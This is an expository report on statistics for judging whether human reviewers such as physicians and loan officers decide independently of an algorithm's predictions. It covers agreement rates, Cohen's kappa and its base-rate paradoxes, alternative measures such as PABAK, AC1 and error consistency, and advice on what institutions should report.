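# Measuring whether people decide independently of an algorithm's predictions

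## What agreement and independence mean

In many institutions, a statistical model now estimates how likely something is, such as a dangerous bleed or an unpaid loan, and a doctor or loan officer sees the estimate and makes the decision. The usual argument for keeping a person involved is that they will catch the model's mistakes and notice what its data leave out. Institutions often check whether this happens by measuring how often the person and the model agree. But they can be wrong to treat high agreement as rubber-stamping and low agreement as independent judgement, as they tend to do. One reason is that "independent" has at least four meanings, and the agreement rate bears on each of them differently.

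In this report, the *reviewer* is the person who makes the final decision on a case, and the *predictor* is the algorithm, score or model whose output bears on that case.

### A clinical case and a lending case

When a patient arrives in an emergency department with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, a physician has to admit them or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score for this decision, combines nine patient characteristics, including haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and heart failure, into a whole number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home, so a score above 1 can be treated as a recommendation to admit. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,617 patients with such bleeding at three hospitals. It recorded an adverse outcome if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the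 bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

The lending case is invented. A lender receives 1,000 applications. Its predictor estimates the probability of default from the application form and the credit record, and any probability above the lender's cut-off of 15 percent leads to a recommendation to refuse. A loan officer, who may also have talked to the applicant, then grants or refuses the loan. The lender later learns whether applicants repay or default, but only for the loans the officer granted, a problem statisticians call selective labels. The bleeding study has a milder version of this problem, because readmissions reveal many of the patients whom physicians should not have discharged.

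### The two-by-two table

Suppose the lender's 1,000 applications come out like this:

| | Predictor: refuse | Predictor: grant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer refuses | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Officer grants | 60 | 760 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the predictor's recommendation, here (140 + 760) / 1,000, or 90 percent. The other 100 cases are *divergences*, which were 60 loans granted against a recommendation to refuse and 40 refused against a recommendation to grant. A divergence is an *override* only if the reviewer had the predictor's output when deciding. Disagreements in the bleeding study are divergences but not necessarily overrides, because Alur and colleagues compared the physicians' decisions with what a cut-off rule would have done, which does not require any physician to have seen the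 score.

The *flag rate* is the share of cases the predictor marks as positive. For the lender, positive means likely to default, and the flag rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the condition or outcome is actually present, which can't be calculated from the table. The two rates can differ widely. Among the bleeding patients, the base rate was about 42 percent, but the score flagged 80 percent at the usual cut-off and physicians admitted 86 percent, so both erred heavily on the side of admission.

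*Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that a reviewer or predictor correctly identifies, and *specificity* is the share of actual negatives correctly identified. At the usual cut-off, the score had a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 33 percent, compared with 99 and 24 percent for the physicians. Calculating these figures requires the actual outcomes as well as the decisions of the score and the physicians.

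The agreement rate depends on the cut-off someone chooses for the score. If physicians admit 86 percent of patients and the score flags 80 percent, the two must agree on at least 66 percent of patients, because groups that large have to overlap. Raising the cut-off to "above 7", the setting at which Alur and colleagues found the score most accurate overall, lowers the flag rate to 40 percent. Agreement can then be no higher than 54 percent, even though the physicians' decisions are the same.

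### Four claims

Here $R$ is the reviewer's decision, $P$ is the predictor's output, $Y$ is the true outcome and $X$ is the data the predictor uses. Someone who calls a reviewer independent may mean any of the following.

1. The decisions and the outputs are statistically unrelated, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other: $\Pr(R \mid P) = \Pr(R)$.
2. The two sides' errors are unrelated once the truth is fixed. Among true positives, knowing that the predictor missed a case is no help in guessing whether the reviewer missed it too, and likewise among true negatives: $\Pr(R \mid P, Y) = \Pr(R \mid Y)$.
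3. The reviewer would have made the same decision if the output had been different, or if there had been none.
4. The reviewer uses relevant information that the predictor lacks, so that $R$ helps to predict $Y$ even after one has taken $X$ into account.

A reviewer who decides by tossing a fair coin satisfies the first three claims but fails the fourth, and contributes nothing. The toss doesn't depend on the predictor's output, and its errors are unrelated to the predictor's errors. The expected agreement rate is 50 percent at any flag rate, which someone reading a monthly report might mistake for strong scepticism.

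Competent reviewers, by contrast, nearly always fail the first. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of two competent jurors who do not influence each other. The truth is a common cause of both opinions, so a "guilty" opinion from juror 1 makes it more probable that the defendant is guilty, and therefore that juror 2 will also say "guilty".

Two accurate people can agree on most cases even if neither influences the other. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and two people who have never met each decide 90 percent of cases correctly, with unrelated errors. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), a study comparing human and machine vision, gives a formula for the expected share of cases that two observers both get right or both get wrong. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is $p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Here that is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82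 percent. Since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer, the pair agree on 82 percent of cases, whereas two people tossing coins would agree on 50 percent. An institution should therefore worry more about a reviewer whose decisions are unrelated to a good predictor's outputs than about one whose decisions track them.

The jurors' case does not refute the second claim, because that claim holds the truth fixed. The claim fails when the reviewer and predictor share some other cause. If a credit bureau has recorded a debt against the wrong person, the lender's predictor and a loan officer who has never seen its output may both reject that person. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunshine putting all the jurors in a lenient mood, which correlates their errors. They prove that opinions which do not cause one another are independent once one conditions on *all*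 their common causes. Conditioning on the truth alone is enough if the truth is the only common cause, which they think is rare in real settings. An auditor who finds that a reviewer and a predictor make the same mistakes therefore cannot yet conclude that one copied the other, because both may have worked from the same file.

Only the third claim is about causation. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested a version of it that doesn't require defining a correct decision. Admissions officers at a selective US university reviewed 19,545 applications, each shown with a score from 1 to 10. Two similarly accurate models had scored every applicant, giving different scores to 73 percent of them, and the officers saw the score from one model, chosen by chance. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, so the first claim does not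 hold. Yet among applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21). The officers seem to have responded mostly to qualities of the applicants that the models' scores also reflected.

This result is less conclusive than it may sound. The standard error of 0.33 points leaves room for an effect of about one point, which would be large given that officers admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants. The experiment also compared one score with another and did not test decisions made without a score. Finally, the estimate is an average, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out completely. For example, a reviewer might toss a coin, follow the output on heads and do the opposite on tails. A different output would have reversed every decision, so the third claim fails in every case. But the decisions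 are statistically unrelated to the outputs, and the average effect of a more favourable output is zero.

An algorithm can also influence a decision without changing what the decision-maker believes. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decision-makers who face a penalty whenever they deviate from a recommendation, such as a doctor who fears the consequences of not testing a patient with a high predicted risk. In the model, this penalty makes people follow the algorithm more often than their information warrants. The doctor orders the test without becoming more convinced that the patient needs it.

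Influence is not bad in itself. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that whether a second expert's agreement gives an onlooker further reason to believe the first depends on whether the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second expert can meet that condition even after hearing the first, by looking for objections the first missed and finding that they fail. The third claim is false of a reviewer who weighs good advice in this way, but that reviewer may still judge well.

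Goldman's contrasting case is the "non-discriminating reflector", who agrees with the first expert at the same rate whether that expert is right or wrong. The rate can be below 100 percent. Suppose a loan officer accepts 80 percent of recommendations, without regard to which ones are sound. The officer overrides the other 20 percent, but the officer's agreement is not evidence that a recommendation is sound, because it is equally likely either way. If a colleague with the same override rate rejects mostly mistaken recommendations, that colleague's agreement is evidence. Barnett reaches the related view that when one could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs alone. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions is not always true and that his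 formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The conclusion about the loan officer does not depend on that principle, since it follows from the equal rates of agreement alone.

Alur and colleagues set out to test the fourth claim, which can be true even if the person predicts less accurately than the algorithm. The physicians' decisions matched the later outcome for 55 percent of patients, compared with 60 percent for the score at its usual cut-off. But their decisions helped distinguish between patients whose nine inputs were identical, which no model built only on those inputs could do. One plausible source of this extra information is conversation with patients. A physician can ask about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not included in the score.

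Alur and colleagues' framework excludes cases where the decision itself changes the outcome, as a hospital admission may. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, adapts their test to interventions. It treats a positive result as a necessary condition for expertly targeted action, but not as proof of it.

The table below sets the claims against five kinds of reviewer, on the assumption that the predictor is fairly good but makes some errors.

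| Reviewer | 1. Unrelated decisions | 2. Unrelated errors | 3. Same decision regardless | 4. Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accurate, never sees the output, has separate evidence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate, never sees the output, uses the predictor's own data | No | Usually no | Yes | No |
| Copies the output | No | No | No | No |
| Weighs the output against evidence of their own | No | Usually no | No | Yes |

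### Which claim a user needs

A hospital that wants clinicians to improve on a score needs the fourth claim to be true. If it also relies on them to catch the score's errors, it needs something close to the second, because clinicians who make the same errors as the score will catch few of them. A lender also cares mostly about the fourth claim, since it wants to know whether the loans its officers grant against the recommendation get repaid.

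Regulators lean towards the third. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that, under those calling for "meaningful" oversight, reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on it. This standard limits the algorithm's influence and requires attention to other evidence, but a reviewer can meet it even if the output sometimes persuades them.

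Which claim a researcher needs depends on the research question. Someone asking whether people and machines solve a task in the same way will look at shared errors, as Geirhos and colleagues did, while someone studying persuasion needs the third claim. The first claim is useful mainly for calculating the chance agreement that statistics such as Cohen's kappa subtract.

The lender's 90 percent agreement rate is consistent with almost any answer on the other three. For example, it doesn't show whether the officer and the predictor make the same errors. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 90 percent of cases. They can also agree on 90 percent if each is right only 60 percent of the time and they make most of their mistakes on the same cases.

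Measuring influence requires knowing what the officers thought beforehand. The lender's table could have come from officers who never saw the output, or from officers who at first disagreed with it on 300 applications and then changed their minds on 200. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation *given* that their own prior judgement differed from it. Reliance is undefined where the two already agreed. An agreement rate combines those cases with the ones where the person changed their mind.

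Whether the officer's decisions add information to the predictor's recommendations depends on who was right in the 100 divergences, and the table does not include outcomes. The agreement rate does limit how much the two can differ in accuracy. In a yes-or-no decision, their accuracy can differ only on the cases where they diverge, so the officer can be at most 10 percentage points more or less accurate than the predictor. At 100 percent agreement, they are equally accurate, and the officer's decisions contain no information that the predictor's recommendations did not already contain.

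## Computing agreement and allowing for base rates

The lender's officer and predictor agree on 90 percent of applications. They would agree on many of these even if their decisions were unrelated, because the officer grants 82 percent of loans and the predictor recommends granting 80 percent. Cohen's kappa, the most widely used agreement statistic, subtracts this chance agreement. But someone who wants to know whether a reviewer decides independently usually needs to compare the observed agreement with how often a competent reviewer and a fairly good predictor would agree if the reviewer never saw the predictor's output. That rate depends on how accurate each of them is and how common the condition is.

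### Raw agreement, chance agreement and kappa

Any set of yes-or-no decisions falls into four shares that add up to 1.

| | Predictor flags | Predictor does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides yes | $a$ | $b$ |
| Reviewer decides no | $c$ | $d$ |

"Yes" is the decision that a flag recommends, which for the lender is a refusal. The reviewer's yes rate is $r = a + b$, the flag rate is $q = a + c$, and raw agreement is $A_o = a + d$. If the two sides kept these rates but their decisions were unrelated, both would be positive on a share $rq$ of cases and both negative on a share $(1-r)(1-q)$. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, and kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

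$$A_c = rq + (1-r)(1-q), \qquad \kappa = \frac{A_o - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

For the lender, chance agreement is 0.18 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.80, or 0.692. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or 0.68.

In a two-by-two table, kappa is zero exactly when the two sides' decisions are statistically independent. To see why, note that the four shares add up to 1, so $d = 1 - r - q + a$ and raw agreement is $1 - r - q + 2a$. Multiplying out the formula for chance agreement gives $1 - r - q + 2rq$. The difference between them is

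$$A_o - A_c = 2(a - rq)$$

This is zero only if $a = rq$. Once $r$ and $q$ are fixed, $a$ determines the other three shares, so all four then match the values for unrelated decisions. (With three or more possible answers this no longer holds, and kappa can be zero even though the decisions are related.)

Kappa therefore tests the first of the four claims about independence, that the decisions are unrelated to the outputs. A reviewer who tosses a coin has an expected kappa of zero, so anyone who equates low agreement with independent judgement would have to count this as a perfect result. Xie points out in *Agree or Disagree?* that a reviewer who always gives the same answer also has a kappa of zero, whatever the raw agreement. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two observers seem to agree equally well with a third, although one of the two has answered "No"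 every time. A fourth observer's answers are statistically unrelated to the third's answers but still match them in 68 percent of cases.

Real data can come close to this extreme. *Evaluation of Small and Large Language Models* compared language models with clinicians at grading how fit surgical patients were for anaesthesia. In one group of 47 patients, nearly all of them grade III, kappa was exactly 0 for all six models. Kappa between the clinicians was −0.25, although they gave the same grade to 55 percent of these patients and never differed by more than one grade.

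### Expected agreement without influence

Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, derives how often two people who judge the same cases separately should agree, given the base rate and each person's sensitivity and specificity. Here $\pi$ is the base rate, $s_R$ and $s_P$ are the sensitivities of the reviewer and the predictor, and $t_R$ and $t_P$ are their specificities. The derivation assumes the second of the four claims, that the reviewer's and predictor's errors are unrelated among cases with the same true answer.

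Among true positives, both sides are right with probability $s_R s_P$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-s_R)(1-s_P)$. They agree in either event. The same reasoning applies to true negatives, with specificities in place of sensitivities. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the expected agreement:

$$A_e = \pi\,[s_R s_P + (1-s_R)(1-s_P)] + (1-\pi)\,[t_R t_P + (1-t_R)(1-t_P)]$$

Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a predictor has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.68 + 0.03, or 71 percent, of positive cases and 0.855 + 0.005, or 86 percent, of negative cases. Overall agreement is the average of these two figures, weighted by the share of positive and negative cases, so it rises as positives become rarer. They agree on 78.5 percent of all cases if half are positive, and on 85.7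 percent if only 2 percent are positive.

The other statistics change much more, as this table shows for the same two sides.

| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 78.5% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| Chance agreement | 50.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% | 79.9% | 83.5% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Share of flagged cases the reviewer rejects | 28% | 44% | 59% | 72% | 84% |

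Suppose the reviewer is a doctor who spends mornings in a specialist clinic, where half the patients have the condition, and afternoons in a screening clinic, where 2 percent do. The doctor never sees the predictor's output, and each is as accurate in one clinic as in the other. A manager who looked at rejected flags would wrongly conclude that the doctor trusts the predictor in the morning and ignores it in the afternoon, while one who looked at raw agreement would wrongly conclude that the doctor follows it slightly more closely in the afternoon.

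Counting cases makes the rise in rejected flags easier to understand. Of 10,000 people in the screening clinic, 200 have the condition. The predictor flags 170 of them and 980 of the 9,800 others, so 85 percent of its 1,150 flags are false alarms, and a doctor who never made a mistake would reject that many. The doctor in the example rejects 965 flags, or 84 percent, and 931 of those are false alarms. In the specialist clinic only 10.5 percent of flags are false alarms, so rejecting 28 percent is too many, and most of the rejections are mistakes. The doctor makes better decisions about flags in the screening clinic, even though the 84 percent rejection rate there looks like stubbornness.

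Kappa falls because there is less truth for the two sides to respond to in common. Subtracting chance agreement from expected agreement leaves

$$A_e - A_c = 2\pi(1-\pi)(s_R + t_R - 1)(s_P + t_P - 1)$$

The last two brackets measure how well each side tells positives from negatives, and both equal 0.75 at every base rate. But $\pi(1-\pi)$ falls from 0.25 when half of cases are positive to about 0.02 when 2 percent are. The agreement beyond chance therefore falls to a thirteenth of what it was, while its maximum possible value, $1 - A_c$, falls only to a third.

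Raw agreement can stay the same or fall as positives become rarer. In Gwet's example, both sides correctly classify 90 percent of positives and 90 percent of negatives. Raw agreement is then 82 percent at every base rate, while kappa drops from 0.64 at a base rate of 50 percent to 0.07 at 1 percent. If both sides were better at recognising positives than negatives, raw agreement would fall as positives became rarer.

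The bleeding study is a case of this last kind. Given the sensitivities and specificities that Alur and colleagues found, and a base rate of 42 percent, we would expect physicians who never looked at the score to agree with it on 97 percent of the patients who had an adverse outcome and 59 percent of those who did not. That is about 75 percent overall, well above the 66 percent minimum that the two admission rates impose. A hospital that observed 75 percent agreement would therefore have no reason to suspect that its physicians were following the score.

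The formula requires the true outcomes, which the lender lacks for every application its officers refused. It also treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but a screening clinic may see milder and more ambiguous cases than a specialist clinic. Thompson and Walter (1988) discuss kappa's strong dependence on the true base rate in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*. They also warn that the quality of measurement may vary and that the errors of paired measurements may not be independent.

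### The kappa paradoxes

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, examine two oddities of kappa that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. First, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if both sides answer yes to most cases, or both answer no to most. Second, at the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when the two sides' yes rates are far apart than when they are close. Gwet's invented tables of 100 cases each illustrate both.

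| Raters' yes rates | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80% and 80% | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| 60% and 70% | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 54% | 0.13 |
| 60% and 30% | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 46% | 0.26 |

When both raters say yes to 80 percent of cases instead of 50 percent, kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.38 at the same raw agreement. When one rater's yes rate stays at 60 percent and the other's drops from 70 to 30 percent, kappa doubles, although most people would say the raters now differ more.

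Both effects come from the way kappa defines chance, and a formula that Xie takes from Byrt, Bishop and Carlin makes this explicit. Let $u = a - d$, the difference between the shares of joint yeses and joint noes, and let $v = b - c$, the difference between the two sides' yes rates. Byrt and colleagues call these the prevalence index and the bias index. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{(2A_o - 1) - u^2 + v^2}{1 - u^2 + v^2}$$

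If raw agreement stays the same and is below 100 percent, a larger imbalance between joint yeses and joint noes lowers kappa, and a larger gap between the two yes rates raises it. For example, a loan officer who used to refuse about as many applicants as the predictor recommended refusing might begin to refuse many more. If raw agreement stays the same, kappa can go up, and a lender who reads it in a monthly report could wrongly conclude that the officer and the predictor are converging.

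### Remedies and what they hide

The simplest remedy is to report agreement on positive and negative cases separately. Positive agreement is $2a/(2a+b+c)$, the share of all yeses, from both sides, that the other side matched. Negative agreement is $2d/(2d+b+c)$. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed this pair of figures, and *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* argues that they are the most informative summary for clinicians. For the lender, agreement is 74 percent on refusals and 94 percent on grants, a difference that can't be seen in the overall figure of 90 percent.

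Separate figures for positive and negative agreement still depend on the base rate and do not allow for chance. In the worked example, the competent doctor's positive agreement falls from 76 percent in the specialist clinic to 21 percent in the screening clinic, where a doctor who tossed a coin would reach 19 percent. The two doctors differ much more in negative agreement, which is 92 percent for the competent doctor and 64 percent for the coin-tosser, so quoting only one of the two figures can mislead.

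Other statisticians have tried to keep a single number. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is $2A_o - 1$, the value the formula above gives when $u$ and $v$ are both zero. Lopsided answers affect it only through raw agreement. But because PABAK is just raw agreement on another scale, it adds no information and has all the weaknesses that led people to correct for chance.

Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance agreement but defines it differently. It sets chance agreement at $2m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the average of the two sides' yes rates. As Xie explains it, Gwet reasons that raters guess on only some unknown share of cases, so the correction should never exceed 50 percent. When both sides nearly always say no, Gwet's chance agreement is close to zero, whereas Cohen's is close to 100 percent. AC1 is 0.71 for the table in which both raters say yes to 80 percent of cases and 0.60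 for the balanced one, whereas kappa is higher for the balanced table.

The drawback of these measures appears when a reviewer is not trying. The next table adds a doctor in the screening clinic who always decides no.

| Measure | Worked example, base rate 50% | Worked example, base rate 2% | Always decides no, base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 78.5% | 85.7% | 88.5% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0 |
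| Positive agreement | 76% | 21% | 0% |
| Negative agreement | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| PABAK | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AC1 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The doctor who always decides no, without looking at any patient, scores higher than the competent doctor on raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. Only on kappa and positive agreement is the competent doctor's score higher. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer Bangdiwala's B, which divides the sum of the squares of the two agreeing cells by the chance agreement $A_c$, partly because it stays closest to raw agreement when the answers are lopsided. But raw agreement is misleading then, and B also gives the doctor who always decides no a higher score than the competent one, 0.89 against 0.84.

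A real dataset shows the same problem. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators' raw agreement on this question was 84 percent, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. One evaluator answered "individual" for all 57 trials, while the other two answered "community" 4 and 6 times, so the three never all answered "community" for the same trial. The high AC1 correctly reflects how often the evaluators gave the same answer, but it is no evidence that they could recognise the rarer kind of trial. The 95 percent interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, which better reflects how little the data could establish on that point. Zec and colleagues nonetheless conclude that AC1 would always be the appropriate choice.

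Readers also tend to apply kappa's verbal labels to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. The labels are doubtful even for kappa, because they differ between scales. The lender's 0.68 is "substantial" on one popular scale that Xie lists, "good" on another and "fair to good" on a third.

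An auditor who can choose the cases can reduce the effect of base rates without a new statistic. A teaching note, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, recommends selecting a roughly balanced set. At 90 percent raw agreement, kappa is 0.80 if the two raters agree on yes as often as they agree on no, and still 0.76 if one kind of agreement is 2.6 times as common as the other. A hospital could build such a set from old cases with known outcomes and use it to compare doctors. The resulting kappa would describe performance on that set, though, not on the cases doctors see on an ordinary working day.

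### Is dependence on prevalence a fault?

Some statisticians think the remedies solve a problem that does not exist. Vach (2005), as summarised by Xie, argues that kappa is meant to depend on how often each side's answer is actually yes, because 90 percent agreement means less when both sides' answers are almost all no. Kappa also depends on how common the condition truly is, but Vach considers that dependence negligible. Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda similarly see no paradox in a kappa of zero, which they take to mean either that the raters fail to detect the differences between patients or that the patients hardly differ.

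Xie replies that kappa is hard to interpret because it shifts so much with the yes rates, and that two qualified professionals who agree on 80 or 90 percent of cases must be reliable to some degree. The second reply is weak because the doctor who always decides no agrees with the predictor on 88.5 percent of cases, and that agreement would not be evidence of reliability even if the doctor were well qualified.

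A study of gallbladder surgery also supports kappa's defenders, although it presents its result as an instance of the paradox. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* compared two ways of recording whether the surgeon had reached the "critical view of safety", a clear sight of the anatomy before cutting. The AI system's records and the surgeons' written reports each matched the experts' verdict in 73.8 percent of operations, yet kappa was 0.45 for the AI and 0.13 for the reports. The lower kappa reflected a real failure that the identical agreement rates did not show. The reports recorded the view as achieved in nearly every operation, including about nine in ten of those where the experts judged it was not.

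Vach's claim that kappa's dependence on the true base rate is negligible is harder to accept. In the worked example, kappa falls from 0.57 to 0.13 even though the sensitivities and specificities stay the same. The lower figure correctly describes agreement at the screening clinic, where the doctor and the predictor together make 1,800 positive calls but both call only 185 patients positive. But when a hospital compares kappa between clinics or between years, the differences may reflect how common the condition is among the patients rather than how the doctors decide.

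The adjusted measures have also been criticized, as *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* notes, for describing an "ideal" situation rather than the clinical setting that produced the data. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI findings on chest X-rays, reports notably higher values for PABAK and AC1 than for kappa, but bases its interpretation on kappa. It does so because removing every effect of prevalence seemed to contradict the nature of most diseases, and because the radiologists and the AI had disagreed on at least one diagnosis for every third patient. The study adds that no reliability measure quite fitted its data, because all of them assume independent ratings and the radiologists had seen the AI's findings.

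### Agreement above the expected level

A hospital that knows the outcomes and computes expected agreement correctly may find that its doctors agree with the predictor more often than expected, even if they aren't following it. The calculation assumes that the doctors' errors are unrelated to the predictor's, but errors can be related without any copying.

The most common reason is that some cases are harder than others. In the specialist clinic, suppose that half of the patients with the condition have obvious signs and half have faint ones. The doctor and the predictor both recognise every obvious case, but the doctor recognises 60 percent of the faint ones and the predictor 70 percent, so the overall sensitivities are still 0.80 and 0.85. Suppose also that half of the healthy patients are easy to clear and both clear all of them, while the doctor clears 90 percent of the rest and the predictor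 80 percent. The specificities are then still 0.95 and 0.90. Within each group, the doctor's errors are unrelated to the predictor's.

Agreement on the obvious cases is now 100 percent, and on the faint ones it is 0.42 + 0.12, or 54 percent. Agreement across all patients with the condition is therefore 77 percent, compared with the formula's 71. For healthy patients it is 87 percent instead of 86. Overall, the doctor and the predictor agree on 82 percent of patients, 3.5 points above the expected level, even though the doctor has never seen the predictor's output. They also both miss the condition in 6 percent of the patients who have it, twice the 3 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. In general, agreement on truly positive cases exceeds the formula's prediction by twice the covariance, across those cases, between the doctor's chance of being right and the predictor's. The same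 holds for truly negative cases.

Shared data have the same effect, as with the debt recorded against the wrong person. A hospital can narrow the gap by computing expected agreement separately for groups of similarly difficult cases, but only for the kinds of difficulty it can measure.

Agreement at the expected level does not rule out influence either. A doctor with separate evidence may be especially good at the cases the predictor gets wrong. Working without the predictor, such a doctor would agree with it less often than the formula predicts, and some copying could raise agreement to the predicted figure. The doctor's measured sensitivity and specificity may also already include the effect of following the predictor, if the hospital measured them while its output was on the screen. Separating copying from shared difficulty requires varying what the reviewer sees or recording the reviewer's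 judgment before the output is shown.

### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues developed error consistency, a version of kappa better suited to this question. It is computed on whether each answer was right or wrong, instead of on the answers themselves. The observed agreement is the share of cases that both sides got right or both got wrong, and the expected agreement comes from the formula already given for two observers with unrelated errors.

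In a yes-or-no decision, the observed overlap equals raw agreement, so error consistency differs from kappa only in the expected overlap it subtracts. In the specialist clinic, the doctor and the predictor are each right on 87.5 percent of patients. The expected overlap is 0.875² + 0.125², or 78.1 percent, and the observed overlap is 78.5 percent, which gives an error consistency of 0.02. Kappa for the same decisions was 0.57, nearly all of it because the doctor and the predictor are both usually right.

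The remaining 0.02 arises because both sides do worse on patients with the condition than on those without it, which is a small case of shared difficulty. In the version with obvious and faint signs, error consistency rises to 0.18.

Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency for people and image-recognition networks that sorted the same pictures into 16 categories. The pictures had been reduced to outlines, silhouettes or misleading textures. People made errors on the same pictures much more often than expected by chance, even though they named what they saw without discussing it. Sixteen networks were even more consistent with one another than people were, perhaps partly because they had learned from the same images and shared much of their design. Consistency between people and networks was close to zero for two of the three kinds of picture. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar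 errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to be using the same strategy.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as a probability of copying, which can make it look like a measure of rubber-stamping. The interpretation assumes that one side copies the other's response with some fixed probability and otherwise answers independently, at random, with the same distribution of answers. Under this model, if the two sides are equally accurate, an error consistency of 0.18 would mean that one side copied 18 percent of its responses.

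The result is correct for that model, but copying cannot be inferred from error consistency. In the specialist clinic with obvious and faint signs, error consistency is 0.18 even though the doctor copied nothing. Klein and colleagues use the model to simulate data and plan experiments, not to detect actual copying.

Their paper also shows that error consistency can be high only if the two accuracies are close. If one side is right on 95 percent of cases and the other on 80 percent, it cannot exceed about 0.35, even if the less accurate side also errs on every case that the more accurate side gets wrong. If one side is perfect and the other is not, it is zero. Klein and colleagues therefore suggest tasks on which accuracy is around 75 percent, and no higher than 90 percent. An experimenter can arrange that by blurring the pictures, but a hospital cannot choose how hard its cases are, and the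 doctor in the screening clinic is right 95 percent of the time.

Measuring agreement precisely also takes many trials. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, intervals for kappa were still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the difference between humans and machines in an earlier benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per side. When they added intervals to that benchmark, people were still more consistent with one another than with machines, but many of the differences between individual networks did not hold up.

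### What to report

The four counts are the most useful figures an institution can publish, because a reader can use them to compute every measure in this section that doesn't need the outcomes. Any single rate should come with the flag rate and the reviewer's own yes rate. It also helps to report the two directions of divergence separately. The lender's officer went against 30 percent of the recommendations to refuse and 5 percent of those to grant, a difference that the overall figure of 10 percent doesn't show.

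*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, which examined a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull at a British teleradiology company, is a reasonable example to follow. It reports overall, positive and negative agreement with exact 95 percent intervals, along with kappa, PABAK and AC1. Its positive agreement differs from the one defined above. Following US Food and Drug Administration guidance, the audit uses the radiologist's reading as the reference, so positive agreement is the share of the radiologist's positive scans that the tool also marked positive.

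Where outcomes are available, the report should use the base rate of each site or period to calculate expected agreement, and show it next to the observed figure. If doctors at one clinic reject 28 percent of flags and doctors at another reject 84 percent, both might be rejecting flags at exactly the rates expected from their clinics' base rates.

Intervals matter most when flags are few, as they usually are for rare conditions. The screening clinic's predictor would flag about 23 people in every 200. If the doctor rejected 19 of them, the rejection rate would be 83 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of 61 to 95 percent. A doctor who rejected none of 20 flags could still have a long-run rejection rate of up to 17 percent, so a short run of acceptances is poor evidence of rubber-stamping. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Remote Monitoring in Children with Mixed Dentition*, a pilot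 study of only 20 children, compared an AI system's dental assessments with clinical examinations. Observed agreement ranged from 65 to 100 percent, but the intervals extended as low as 40.8 percent, and kappa ranged from −0.14 to 0.64.

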